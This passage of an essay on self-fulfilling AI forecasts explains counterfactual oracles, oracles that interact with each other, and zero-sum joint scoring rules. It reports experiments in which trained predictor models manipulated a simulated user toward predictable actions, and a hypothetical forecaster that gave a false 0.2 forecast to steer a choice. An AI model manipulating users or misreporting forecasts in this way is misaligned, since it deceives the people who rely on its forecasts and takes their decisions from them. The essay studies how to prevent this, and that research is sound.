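If a thousand founders each pick the highest forecast on their own lists, investors can't fund them all, and forecasts that would each have come true alone may all fail. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about their Guardrail, which checks releases one at a time even though many individually acceptable releases could together pose an unacceptable risk.

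One reply is to ask investors to consent to the procedure. They could learn in advance that founders may choose among true forecasts, and the oracle could seal each list and publish it once the outcome is known, so that anybody could check what the chooser had seen. Investors still couldn't consent to the particular choice, because they would have to see the list to do so.

This difficulty is more serious for public questions. When any split of probability between towns A and B would come true, the residents have the best claim to decide where the factory goes. But they are also the audience, so if they all read the list to vote on it, its entries may no longer hold. They could elect somebody to read it for them, or vote beforehand on a rule such as "the most jobs". Either way, they would not see the alternatives before the decision.

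### Forecasts that assume nobody is listening

The difficulties of choosing would disappear if the oracle had only one correct answer to give. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The reward is

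R = I × S,

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score for accuracy. Since only hidden answers count, the oracle does best by forecasting as though its answer will stay hidden.

The experiment used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit v if the prediction stayed hidden, and 0.7v + 0.6p if people read a prediction p. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on the predictions people read did not. For a company with v = 6, the trained network would predict 6, and the company would make 7.8 if people read that prediction. The only self-consistent prediction is 10.5, which the network never learned to give.

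The founder would likewise hear a forecast of 0.4 and then have a chance of 0.31. A counterfactual forecast can still be useful if readers understand that it describes what would have happened if they had never heard it, but it doesn't predict what will happen now that they have.

It also works only for questions that a machine can settle without help. Testing a medical treatment, for example, requires someone to give it even when the oracle's answer is hidden. The method also requires people not to ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. If the first oracle predicts that they will, it will forecast a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, and self-fulfilling forecasts become possible again.

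Hudson and Treutlein think people would probably break this rule, because they would want an answer and would rephrase the question until they got one. They also describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but not of the other's, so the two can agree only on a self-consistent forecast. If two such oracles revised their answers about the founder in turn, starting from 0.4, they would end at 0.1 without any person having chosen that forecast. Avoiding this would require training an oracle to predict what would happen in a world where no oracle can exist, which Hudson and Treutlein say nobody knows how to do.

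### Forecasts for each action

The other solution is to forecast the result of each action, as in the Covid-19 example, and let a person choose the action. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through the action, they stay correct even when everybody reads all of them. The list then doesn't need to be private, and people with a stake in the decision can see all the alternatives beforehand.

A single forecaster may still lie about an action to discourage people from taking it, as in the example where it reported 0.2. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that competition can remove this incentive. At least two forecasters predict the result of every action, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If the person switches to a more predictable action, all the accuracy scores rise equally and the gains cancel.

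Suppose one predictor reports 0.2 for the action whose true chance is 0.5, and the other reports 0.5. The user judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it, and so takes the better action. The predictor that reported 0.2 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.34, against 0.25 for the other, so it loses by 0.09. If both had reported 0.2, either could have gained 0.09 by reporting 0.5 instead. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the action they most prefer and the forecasts for it are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this.

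Forecasts for the actions not taken can still be somewhat wrong. The user can improve them by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions. This gives the predictors an incentive to be accurate about every acceptable action, and nobody risks a disastrous one. The proofs also assume that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves predictors with different information to future work.

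Hudson's experiments used a simulated user with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Hudson designed the training to reward models for influencing the user's choice. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results levelled off early. When models were trained in zero-sum competition, accuracy across all eight actions kept improving and the user ended up better off.

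In another experiment, Hudson took models that had already learned to manipulate the user and tried to train them to stop. The most effective method had each model compete against a slightly different version of itself. This worked faster and more completely than removing the reward for manipulation. The results are encouraging, but a formula stood in for the user, and Hudson has not yet tried the method on real-world data.

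The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to go to but not what to order. If a predictor forecasts that the professor won't enjoy a certain restaurant, the professor might order something cheap there and not enjoy it. The forecast would again influence the outcome, through a choice that the list left out. Longer lists reduce this influence, and a user could still find the best of a million actions in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining actions with the other.

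The founder's case doesn't fit this method perfectly, because Hudson's user is one person who picks one action, while the founder's funding depends on many investors who decide separately. But fixing the amount of investment would remove much of the forecast's influence, perhaps enough to leave only one self-consistent forecast for each amount. The founder and her investors could then discuss the amounts openly, as long as seeing all the forecasts side by side didn't change how hard she worked.
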